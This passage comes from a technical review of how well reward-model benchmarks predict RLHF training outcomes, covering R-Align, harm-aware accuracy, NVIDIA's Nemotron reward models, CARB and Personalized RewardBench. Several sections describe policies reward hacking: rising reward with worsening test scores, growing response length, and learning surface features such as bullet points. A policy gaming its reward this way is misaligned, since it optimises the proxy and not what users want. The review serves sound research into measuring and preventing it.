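This is strong evidence that scalar models can still compete on benchmarks while using a small fraction of the compute to run. It doesn't show that the scalar design is better, because RM-R1 was trained on about 72,000 pairs and the Skywork models on roughly 360 times as many. Language models also supplied or checked many of the Skywork labels. To some extent, the Skywork team moved the written judgments into data preparation, then trained a scalar model to reproduce the verdicts.

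### Why the scores are hard to compare

GPT-4o scores 67.1 on PPE correctness in the Skywork paper and 57.6 in the DeepSeek-GRM paper. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 74.5 on RM-Bench according to the Skywork team and 61.0 according to Chen and colleagues. Different model versions, prompts and scoring rules may each explain part of these gaps. Testers have fewer choices to make about prompts and scoring rules when they evaluate a scalar model.

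A tester can ask a generative model to pick the better of two responses, pick the best of four, or rate each response on its own. Picking from four is harder, so the same model scores lower. Rating each response on its own often produces ties when the ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 10. Suppose a model rates the correct response higher in 60 of 100 pairs, lower in 20, and the same in 20. Its accuracy is 60% if ties count as wrong, 70% if the tester breaks them at random, and 75% if the tester leaves them out. DeepSeek's researchers shuffled the responses and took the first one with the highest score, which breaks ties at random.

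The order of the responses matters when the model compares them directly. Suppose it picks the correct response in either order for 60 of 100 pairs, picks whichever response comes first for 30, and picks the wrong response in either order for 10. It scores 75% on average if the order is random, but 60% if it has to be right in both orders. It would score 90% if the test happened to put the correct response first every time.

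For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tested each generative model with two prompts, one asking for the best of four responses and one asking for a separate rating of each, and reported the better result. This avoids penalising a model for a format that doesn't suit it, but it gives generative models two attempts and scalar models one. It also makes the leaderboard less useful for choosing a reward model for training, because a developer who needs ratings doesn't know how much worse the model did when asked for them.

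In the June 2025 results, a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 67.7, almost ten points below a preview of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. In maths the gap was 28 points. In the later version of the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5. The model may have changed in between, but the smaller model's large lead suggests that the first score depended on more than the ability to judge responses.

Format doesn't always affect scores much. On RMB's lists of responses, DeepSeek-GRM's scores were within half a point of each other whether it saw the whole list or one pair at a time.

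The choice of format also affects how much compute training takes. GRPO needs a reward for every response in a group. For eight responses, that takes eight ratings, 28 comparisons to cover every pair, or 56 to cover every pair in both orders. Comparing each response with one fixed reference takes only eight comparisons, but the reward reflects only whether the response was judged better than the reference.

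### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed reference of this kind to train Qwen3-8B with PPO. The policy received a reward of 1 if the generative reward model preferred its response to one from another model, and −1 if not. Responses much longer than the reference also received −1.

They ran this training with two reward models: RRM-32B, a specialised model, and Qwen3-14B, an ordinary language model given a judging prompt. The two had almost identical accuracy on three benchmarks.

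| | RRM-32B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, HelpSteer3 | 74.7 | 74.1 |
| Accuracy, RewardBench 2 in pairs | 88.5 | 87.9 |
| Accuracy, PPE human votes | 65.1 | 65.2 |
| Spurious correctness, HelpSteer3 | 59.0 | 40.0 |
| Spurious correctness, RewardBench 2 | 36.7 | 20.1 |
| Spurious correctness, PPE human votes | 62.4 | 36.9 |

The RewardBench 2 figures are higher than the leaderboard's because the researchers split each four-way item into three pairs and left out Ties. In training, the reward rose steadily under both models. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B also kept improving on outside tests, but the one trained with RRM-32B got sharply worse on them, so its rising reward reflected reward hacking.

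Lai and colleagues explain the difference by *spurious correctness*, the share of a model's correct verdicts whose reasons don't match a reference explanation:

$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\text{correct verdicts with mismatched reasons}}{\text{all correct verdicts}}.$$

In their illustration, a user says that a presentation went terribly. One response is sympathetic and happens to use bullet points, and the other is cold. A reward model that prefers the first because of its bullet points is right for the wrong reason, and a policy trained with it could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

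The researchers also report a *fidelity score*, the share of all items with both a correct verdict and matching reasons. For RRM-32B on RewardBench 2, it is 88.5% × (1 − 0.367), or 56.0%. For Qwen3-14B it is 70.2%.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations. For RewardBench 2 and PPE, it received the correct label and justified it. For HelpSteer3, which includes written comments from human reviewers, it combined three reviews into one explanation. Gemini 3 Pro also assessed whether each reward model's reasons matched the reference explanation, by identifying the decisive points in the reference and checking whether the reward model's judgment included them.

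### Rewarding the reasons too

The remedy, R-Align, changes the reward used to train the generative reward model. A judgment gets a reward of 1 only if both its verdict is correct and its reasons match the reference. Gemini would have been too expensive to use throughout training, so the open model GPT-OSS-120B checked the reasons instead. For comparison, Lai and colleagues trained the same models with a reward for the verdict alone, much as Chen and colleagues had trained RM-R1.

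They then used each reward model to train Qwen3-8B and averaged the policy's scores on eight tests. The policy started at 53.9.

| Reward model | Accuracy, RewardBench 2 | Spurious correctness, RewardBench 2 | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 82.7 | 24.6 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, verdict reward | 89.2 | 25.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 89.8 | 21.7 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 87.9 | 20.1 | 59.1 |
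| Qwen3-14B, verdict reward | 88.1 | 29.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 92.0 | 14.6 | 61.7 |

The 8-billion-parameter rows are better evidence than the opening contrast because the three reward models share a starting point. Training on verdicts alone raised accuracy by 6.5 points but produced a slightly worse policy. R-Align had nearly the same accuracy as the verdict-only model, but its policy scored 2.1 points higher.

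The larger models fit the explanation less well. Training on verdicts raised spurious correctness from 20.1% to 29.0%, yet the policy improved by 0.3 points. R-Align's policy was better still, but its verdicts were also 3.9 points more accurate, which may account for some of the gain.

All the net improvement over the starting policy came from three chat tests graded by language models. With the larger R-Align model, scores rose from 72.8 to 92.6 on WildBench, from 26.5 to 60.2 on Arena-Hard, and from 42.9 to 55.7 on MultiChallenge. Scores on the five tests of maths, science, coding and following exact instructions all fell, by between 0.4 and 1.4 points. The policy trained with the smaller R-Align model scored much higher than the one trained with its verdict-only counterpart on one maths test (64.2 against 58.3), but lower on following exact instructions (26.9 against 30.3). The paper gives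 one result for each reward model and no measure of how much repeated runs would vary.

### How far the explanation holds

Lai and colleagues report that fidelity scores correlate with the policies' averages at 0.92 to 0.96, depending on the benchmark, while accuracy correlates at only 0.22 to 0.38. These correlations include RRM-32B as well as the six reward models in the table, and recalculating them without RRM-32B gives different results.

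| Benchmark | Accuracy, with RRM-32B | Accuracy, without it | Fidelity, with RRM-32B | Fidelity, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE human votes | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still does better than accuracy, but six reward models are too few to establish a difference of this size. Most of the evidence against accuracy comes from one reward model with a bad result.

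That result could have other causes, because RRM-32B differs from Qwen3-14B in size and training as well as in the reasons it gives. Qwen3-14B belongs to the same model family as the policy, and shared lineage mattered for scalar reward models in the RewardBench 2 study. The size of the failure is also uncertain. The published correlations imply an average of about 54.8 for the policy trained with RRM-32B, which is the lowest of the seven but still above the 53.9 it started from. The correlations may therefore use a checkpoint from before the worst of the decline.

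The measurement may also favor Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the references and judged the matches, because models tend to rate explanations like their own highly. Gemini had the lowest spurious correctness, at 5.6%, 1.7% and 1.6% on the three benchmarks. However, GPT-5 in thinking mode had only 11.7%, 3.4% and 6.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was close behind, so the measure doesn't reward only resemblance to Gemini. The policies' results don't depend on Gemini's verdicts.

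To check Gemini's matching, the researchers had people assess 53 of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3. Gemini's decisions had an F1 score of 0.90 when measured against the human assessments. F1 combines the share of reported matches that are real with the share of real matches found, and 1 is perfect. Qwen3-14B's reasons match about 60% of the time on this benchmark, so a judge that always reported a match would get about 0.75. The check is evidence that Gemini can compare two explanations, but it covered only one model on one benchmark and didn't test whether the reference explanations were right.

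The reference reasons may well be wrong for PPE, whose voters left no reasons. Gemini had to explain each vote afterwards and was instructed to cite tone, brevity or formatting if it found no larger difference. If a voter preferred a response for its bullet points, Gemini could still write a reference about sympathy, and a reward model that gave the true reason would then count as spurious. Lai and colleagues accept that several sound reasons can support one verdict, but they think this rarely matters because the strongest models mostly agree with the references. A model's stated reasons also may not be what produced its verdict, so R-Align might teach a model to write better explanations without changing what it prefers.

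R-Align's training also used Gemini's explanations, which the verdict-only version never received, so part of the gain could come from learning from a stronger model. A fairer comparison would first train both versions to imitate those explanations, then reward only one for its reasons. The two 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 would provide another test. Their accuracy on PPE's human votes differs by only 0.7 points, but their spurious correctness is 46.5% and 30.0%. If spurious correctness affects the policies that reward models train, these two should train noticeably different ones.

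## 2025 to 2026: measures that depend on the policy and the user

A reward model's ranking accuracy on a given test is the same whichever policy it trains, but the results of training can differ greatly. For *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, researchers at Princeton trained four small language models with the same 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model, which ranked 82.8% of their test pairs correctly. Of the 13 reward models they tried, it improved OLMo 2 1B the most, but it left Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B far worse than before training.

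Accuracy also depends on whose preferences count as correct in the test. Most benchmarks use the preferences of a general user, but two newer ones use those of people from a particular culture or of one particular person.

### How a mediocre response can stall training

The Princeton researchers began with how reinforcement learning moves probability between responses. For a single prompt, let $z(y)$ be the logit of response $y$, the number that the softmax function turns into a probability. In the simplest case, where changing one response's logit leaves the others alone, training changes it at the rate

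$$\frac{dz(y)}{dt} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. A response gains if its reward is above average, but its current probability multiplies the gain. A common response with a decent reward can therefore gain faster than a rare one with an excellent reward.

One of their simulations has five possible responses. The table applies the formula to the simulation's starting point, first with the true rewards and then with a reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1.

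| Response | Starting probability | True reward | Push with true rewards | Push with the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 5% | 1 | +0.050 | +0.095 |
| Mediocre | 50% | 0.8 | +0.400 | −0.050 |
| Bad (each of three) | 15% | −1 | −0.150 | −0.015 |

With the true rewards, the push on the mediocre response is eight times the push on the best one. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the best response becomes less likely at first. By the time the mediocre response has 98% of the probability and the best one 1%, the push on the best response is only about 0.002, and the policy hardly changes. With the error in the rewards, only the best response has an above-average reward, so its probability rises from the start.

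The researchers proved that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough initially. If $p$ is the best response's starting probability, the time needed with the true rewards grows at least as fast as $p^{-14/13}$ as $p$ shrinks, and the time needed with the error grows no faster than $p^{-1}$. The guaranteed ratio of the first time to the second therefore grows only as $p^{-1/13}$. This is a weak guarantee, since making the best response a million times rarer multiplies the ratio by about 2.9, but the real ratio may be much larger.

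They sorted reward errors by their effect on training:

| Error | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad response scores above the best one | Harmful, because it can cause reward hacking |
| A bad response that the policy often gives gets a middling score | Harmful, because training can stall around it |
| A response gets the wrong score, but one below the policy's starting average | Benign, unless it is the best response |
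| A response that the policy almost never gives gets the wrong score | Benign |
| A mediocre response that the policy often gives gets a low score | Beneficial, because the policy moves away from it |

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* attributed slow training to scores that vary little. Here the scores vary widely, but training still stalls because of which response gets the middle score.

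The theory covers one prompt, exact gradients and a very simple policy. In a language model, responses share parameters, so learning one changes the probability of others. The researchers extended the theory to account for this. Moving toward the mediocre response doesn't necessarily hinder the policy from reaching the best one if the two have similar features, but the policy may never reach the best one if their features are opposed.

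They also looked for stalling in a real language model. They added two exact constraints to each of 4,000 prompts and trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, giving either half a point for each constraint met or one point only for meeting both. When the policy already met one constraint much more often than the other, it sometimes learned only the easier one with half points. The all-or-nothing reward could teach both, but in about half of the runs the policy learned neither. With other pairs of constraints, half points worked well and the all-or-nothing reward failed. Partial credit can therefore cause stalling, but removing it is risky if the policy rarely produces a complete answer.

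### Harm-aware accuracy

Developers don't have the true reward, so they can't sort a reward model's errors this way in practice. They can still check whether an overrated response scores above the policy's average, because responses below it generally don't gain probability. *Harm-aware accuracy* counts an item as correct if

$$r(x, y_r) < \max\big\{\,r(x, y_c),\ \bar r(x)\,\big\}$$

for every rejected response $y_r$. Here $y_c$ is the chosen response and $\bar r(x)$ is the reward model's average score for the policy's own responses to the prompt. The Princeton researchers estimated that average from ten responses.

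In this invented example, one reward model scores four pairs, and a developer wants to use it on two policies.

| Chosen | Rejected | Ordinary accuracy | Policy A's average | Harm-aware, A | Policy B's average | Harm-aware, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.5 | Right | 1.2 | Right | 0.4 | Right |
| 1.0 | 1.4 | Wrong | 1.8 | Right | 0.6 | Wrong |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | Wrong | 0.7 | Wrong | 0.3 | Wrong |
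| 1.5 | 1.1 | Right | 1.6 | Right | 0.9 | Right |

Ordinary accuracy is 50%. Harm-aware accuracy is 75% for policy A and 50% for policy B. In the second pair, the rejected response scores 1.4. Policy A's responses already average 1.8, so training won't move it toward that response, but 1.4 is above policy B's average.

Harm-aware accuracy is never lower than ordinary accuracy. A reward model that overrates whatever the policy writes will have a high $\bar r(x)$ and pass nearly every item, because the measure doesn't test whether the policy's responses deserve their scores.

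To test it, the researchers trained each of the four policies with all 13 reward models, using RLOO and prompts from UltraFeedback. They repeated each run three times. ArmoRM served as the gold standard, both for labelling the pairs and for measuring how much each policy improved. These are the Spearman correlations between accuracy and improvement, calculated from the published results:

| Policy | Ordinary accuracy | Harm-aware accuracy | Ordinary accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
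|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.11 | 0.41 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 |

The first two columns of correlations use pairs from the training prompts. Harm-aware accuracy does better for the two Llama policies and makes little or no difference for the others. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to reach about 0.56 before chance is unlikely to explain it, and none in these two columns comes close. Qwen3 1.7B Base, a pretrained model with no further training, seems to write responses that score so low that almost no rejected response falls below their average, which makes the two measures nearly identical.

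A developer who picked the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy would have chosen the best of the 13 for both Llama policies. It was the same reward model both times, so the two successes are not fully independent. Picking by ordinary accuracy would have given 74% of the best improvement for the larger Llama and 82% for the smaller. For OLMo, picking by harm-aware accuracy would have been slightly worse, giving 78% of the best improvement against 84% for ordinary accuracy.

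Harm-aware accuracy also doesn't explain the InternLM2 reward model's results. The model scored 85.0% for Llama 3.2 1B, which it ruined, and 85.4% for OLMo, which it improved more than any other reward model did. Weighting each pair by how likely the policy was to write the two responses, which should give less weight to errors on unlikely ones, didn't consistently help either.

The last column is more worrying for benchmark users because, for OLMo, the ranking by accuracy almost exactly reverses the ranking by improvement. The column leaves out Ties and uses ArmoRM's labels, so it isn't the leaderboard score, but the prompts and responses are those of RewardBench 2. All 13 reward models improved OLMo, so a developer who chose by accuracy would have lost some of the possible gain but not damaged the policy. Wen and colleagues had also found accuracy less predictive when the test prompts differed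 from the training prompts.

### Bigger reward models at NVIDIA

A developer could also look for a reward model that is harder to exploit, whichever policy it is used to train. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, a report on NVIDIA's reasoning models, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether size helps by training scalar reward models from four sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct on 82,000 preference pairs. RewardBench scores rose with size, from 92.0 at 7 billion parameters to 93.2 at 14 billion, 93.6 at 32 billion and 95.2 at 72 billion.

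Some of the training pairs resemble the LLMBar pairs in Chat Hard. The researchers made them by using a stronger model's answer to a slightly altered prompt as the rejected response and a weaker model's answer to the original prompt as the chosen one. High Chat Hard scores may partly reflect training on similar pairs.

They then used each reward model to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The 72-billion-parameter reward model gave the best results on ArenaHard, a chat test graded by a language model, when scores were adjusted for style. The policy trained with the smallest reward model scored much better without this adjustment than with it, and its responses grew longer as the reward rose. Response length was much more stable with the largest reward model. Accuracy on AIME25, a competition maths test, was about 3% higher with the largest reward model than with the smallest.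 The choice of reward model changed results on coding tests by no more than 1%.

In this series, the reward model with the highest RewardBench score also gave the best ArenaHard result. Wang and colleagues nevertheless found that, while low-scoring reward models typically led to poor policies, the top scorer didn't necessarily lead to the best one. They suggest that above about 90 points, further gains on RewardBench matter less than how easily a policy can exploit the reward model.

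They also tried to make the smallest reward model safer to use. These three runs all used a weak KL penalty, and the result reported for each is from its best checkpoint before training collapsed.

| Training method, with the 7-billion-parameter reward model | Step of best checkpoint | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token counts equally | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
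| Every response counts equally | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| The same, with rewards squeezed between −1 and 1 | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

Giving every response equal weight removes the extra influence of long ones. Limiting the rewards stops a single extreme score from dominating an update. This limit allowed 400 more steps and raised the ordinary ArenaHard score by 2.1 points, but the adjusted score fell by 0.8, so the longer run may mostly have improved the policy's style.

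With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of these measures, including the KL penalty. That run used a different, stronger policy, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward model's size. The choice of prompts may also have contributed to the stability. Prompts unlike the reward model's training data often made training unstable or caused it to collapse, so the team took its RLHF prompts from the preference data. It also removed maths prompts, which had lowered AIME25 accuracy by 2% in an early experiment.

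Even with the largest reward model, RLHF raised the two 8-billion-parameter Nemotron models' ArenaHard scores by 18 and 20 points but lowered their IFEval scores by about 21. IFEval checks whether a response obeys exact instructions. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss partly to the reward model favouring qualities that conflict with strict constraints. RewardBench, unlike RewardBench 2, has no category for exact constraints, so the reward model's score of 95.2 did not reflect this weakness. A later training stage with a rule-based checker more than made up for the loss.

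### Whose culture?

An English benchmark labelled by one group of people doesn't show whether a reward model works for anyone else. M-RewardBench extended RewardBench to other languages by translating it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* that a translated benchmark still tests the same general abilities. For example, a translated question about a Python program doesn't test whether a reward model can judge answers about Thai customs.

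Their own benchmark, CARB, has 8,576 items covering ten cultures, each with its own language. The questions concern common knowledge, values, safety and language, including idioms. The sources include a guide to the world's cultures, the World Values Survey and existing collections of toxic prompts. A strong language model wrote the chosen response to each question using a reference text about the right culture. Various models wrote the three rejected responses using a reference text that didn't match. Three annotators checked 200 items from each culture and agreed more than 80% of the time.

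The best reward model was Qwen3-235B, used as a judge, with an average of 76.5. Generative models took seven of the top ten places. The best scalar model, the first 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, came fifth with 73.0. Among these ten, a generative model came first in nine of the ten languages. The exception was English, where two scalar models scored 77.5 and 75.9 and Qwen3-235B scored 71.5. Most public preference data is in English, which could explain why models trained on it lose their advantage in other languages.

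Reward models scored well on safety in every culture and lowest on values. Their scores were also lower and varied more in languages with less written material available.

To check CARB against training results, Zhang and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tülu 3 8B SFT with GRPO, on prompts from their own multilingual preference data. They tested the policies on three sets of multilingual questions about culture and regional knowledge. A linear fit on CARB scores accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the results ($r^2 > 0.6$), compared with less than 10% for M-RewardBench scores ($r^2 < 0.1$). In best-of-16 sampling with 20 reward models, CARB again correlated strongly with the results and M-RewardBench weakly.

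This contrasts with Malik and colleagues' PPO runs, in which a reward model's lineage could outweigh its score. Zhang and colleagues started from the same policy and used reward models built on various base models, yet the benchmark predicted the results. Training without a value model may have avoided the lineage effect, or their reward models may have differed more in quality.

A reward model can score well on CARB without much cultural understanding. Zhang and colleagues found that most reward models responded more to surface features, such as language patterns and explicit cultural labels, than to the substance of an answer. The benchmark's design may allow this, because responses based on the wrong culture's reference sometimes name that culture. Each item also has only one correct response, which leaves no room for disagreement within a culture and is a particular problem for questions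 from a survey of values.

### One user at a time

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 response pairs built around individual users. Each pair starts from a question in LaMP-QA, a dataset that records what a particular person wanted from an answer, with about five criteria per question. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a chosen response that followed these criteria and a rejected one that avoided them. The questions cover arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture.

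Ma and colleagues wanted the two responses to be equally good by general standards. Human annotators rated from 1 to 5 how well each response met the user's criteria. Chosen responses averaged 4.84 to 4.93 across the three subjects, and rejected ones averaged 1.44 to 1.49. Their general quality was much closer but still not equal. In society and culture, for example, helpfulness averaged 4.97 for chosen responses and 4.30 for rejected ones.

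That difference matters because the reward model gets no information about the user in the standard test. If the pairs differed only in personal taste, a model that predicts only general preferences should score about 50%. Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate model, scored between 72.4% and 75.9% depending on the subject, and most other models scored in the 60s or low 70s. Ma and colleagues accept that some personal criteria overlap with ordinary helpfulness. The standard score therefore partly measures general quality, and a low score doesn't prove that a reward model is bad at using personal information.

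Gemini's accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1% when it was given the user's actual criteria. Reward models given the user's past questions instead usually did worse than with no user information. They did better when a separate model first turned this history into a list of likely criteria, and often exceeded their accuracy with no user information. A developer who wants personalised rewards will probably need such a step, because ordinary reward models are not trained to use a user's history.

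Style may also help identify the chosen response in some pairs. A simple classifier using only the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", could tell chosen from rejected responses 61% to 65% of the time. That is not far below the accuracy of several reward models, although Ma and colleagues present it as evidence against a stylistic shortcut. Their paraphrasing test is more reassuring, because rewriting every response changed the average accuracy of six scalar reward models by at most 2.1 points.

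They used the same six reward models to guide Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, both in best-of-16 sampling and in PPO. A larger Qwen model then judged how well the outputs met each user's criteria. The untrained policy averaged 0.136.

| Reward model | Average accuracy | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
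| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 3B | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark accuracy came first in both tests, but the one with the lowest came second. The Spearman correlations are only 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Ma and colleagues describe the benchmark as a faithful predictor of how a reward model will steer a policy, but correlations this low across six reward models can't support that claim. They argue that the rankings are statistically sound because each accuracy is measured on about a thousand pairs per subject. That makes each accuracy more certain, but the correlations still rest on only six reward models.

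The PPO results were also erratic. The policy trained with the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 0.361 on lifestyle questions and 0.022 on society and culture. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, so some of these policies may have collapsed in ways that more careful training would have avoided.

The reward model in the last row is the one whose effects differed so much across the Princeton researchers' policies. Here it more than doubled the policy's score in PPO. The results don't contradict each other, because the two studies measured different things, but no single accuracy score could have predicted all of them.

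### Tests chosen by the benchmark's authors

CARB predicts results on cultural questions, and *Personalized RewardBench* was tested on how well responses meet personal criteria. In each case, the same researchers built the benchmark and chose both the downstream test and the older benchmarks to compare it with. M-RewardBench was not designed to predict cultural knowledge, so its weak correlation is unsurprising. It might do better than CARB at predicting how well a policy writes code in response to Korean instructions.

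The link is closest for *Personalized RewardBench*, because the judge scored the policies on the same user criteria that Gemini had followed or avoided when writing the pairs. The judge agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of the pairs, but each pair contrasts a response that meets the criteria with one that avoids them. Outputs from a 0.5-billion-parameter policy will usually fall in between, where judging is harder. The Princeton experiments have a similar link, since ArmoRM both labelled the test pairs and measured the improvement. However, the researchers found similar trends with another reward model as the gold standard and with a GPT model as judge.

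These studies support choosing a benchmark whose content matches the intended use, but they can't establish that one benchmark predicts training results better than another in general. To test that, a group that didn't create any of the benchmarks would have to choose the reward models, policies and downstream tests in advance, then compare all the benchmarks on the same runs. A useful first step would be to swap the existing tests, measuring how well CARB predicts personal satisfaction and how well *Personalized RewardBench* predicts cultural knowledge.

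### Values that rankings don't test

All these benchmarks test whether a reward model prefers the right response from a short list. Two reward models can agree on every item and still score other responses very differently. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in ten open reward models. They gave each model a question about values, such as what the greatest thing ever is, and had it score every token in its vocabulary as the whole answer. This identified each model's highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers.

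Reward models trained for similar purposes ranked tokens substantially differently. Their scores also changed with the question's framing, in ways that resemble human biases, and they tended to overvalue common tokens. Some showed biases against particular identity groups, which the researchers suggest may be a side effect of training for harmlessness. The method scores one-token answers, whereas reward models are trained on full responses, so it is better at revealing odd associations than at predicting what a policy will learn.

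A follow-up by several of the same researchers, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), traced some of the differences to the underlying language models. Using established lists of words linked to psychological traits, they found that reward models built on Llama favoured words about agency, such as achievement and competence, while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, such as warmth and friendship. The difference remained when the preference data and training procedure were identical, and it already appeared in the probabilities those language models gave the words.

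This can't explain the lineage effect in the RewardBench 2 study, where the two groups of reward models shared a pretrained model. But it means that a developer who chooses a base model for its benchmark score may also be choosing some of the values the policy will learn.
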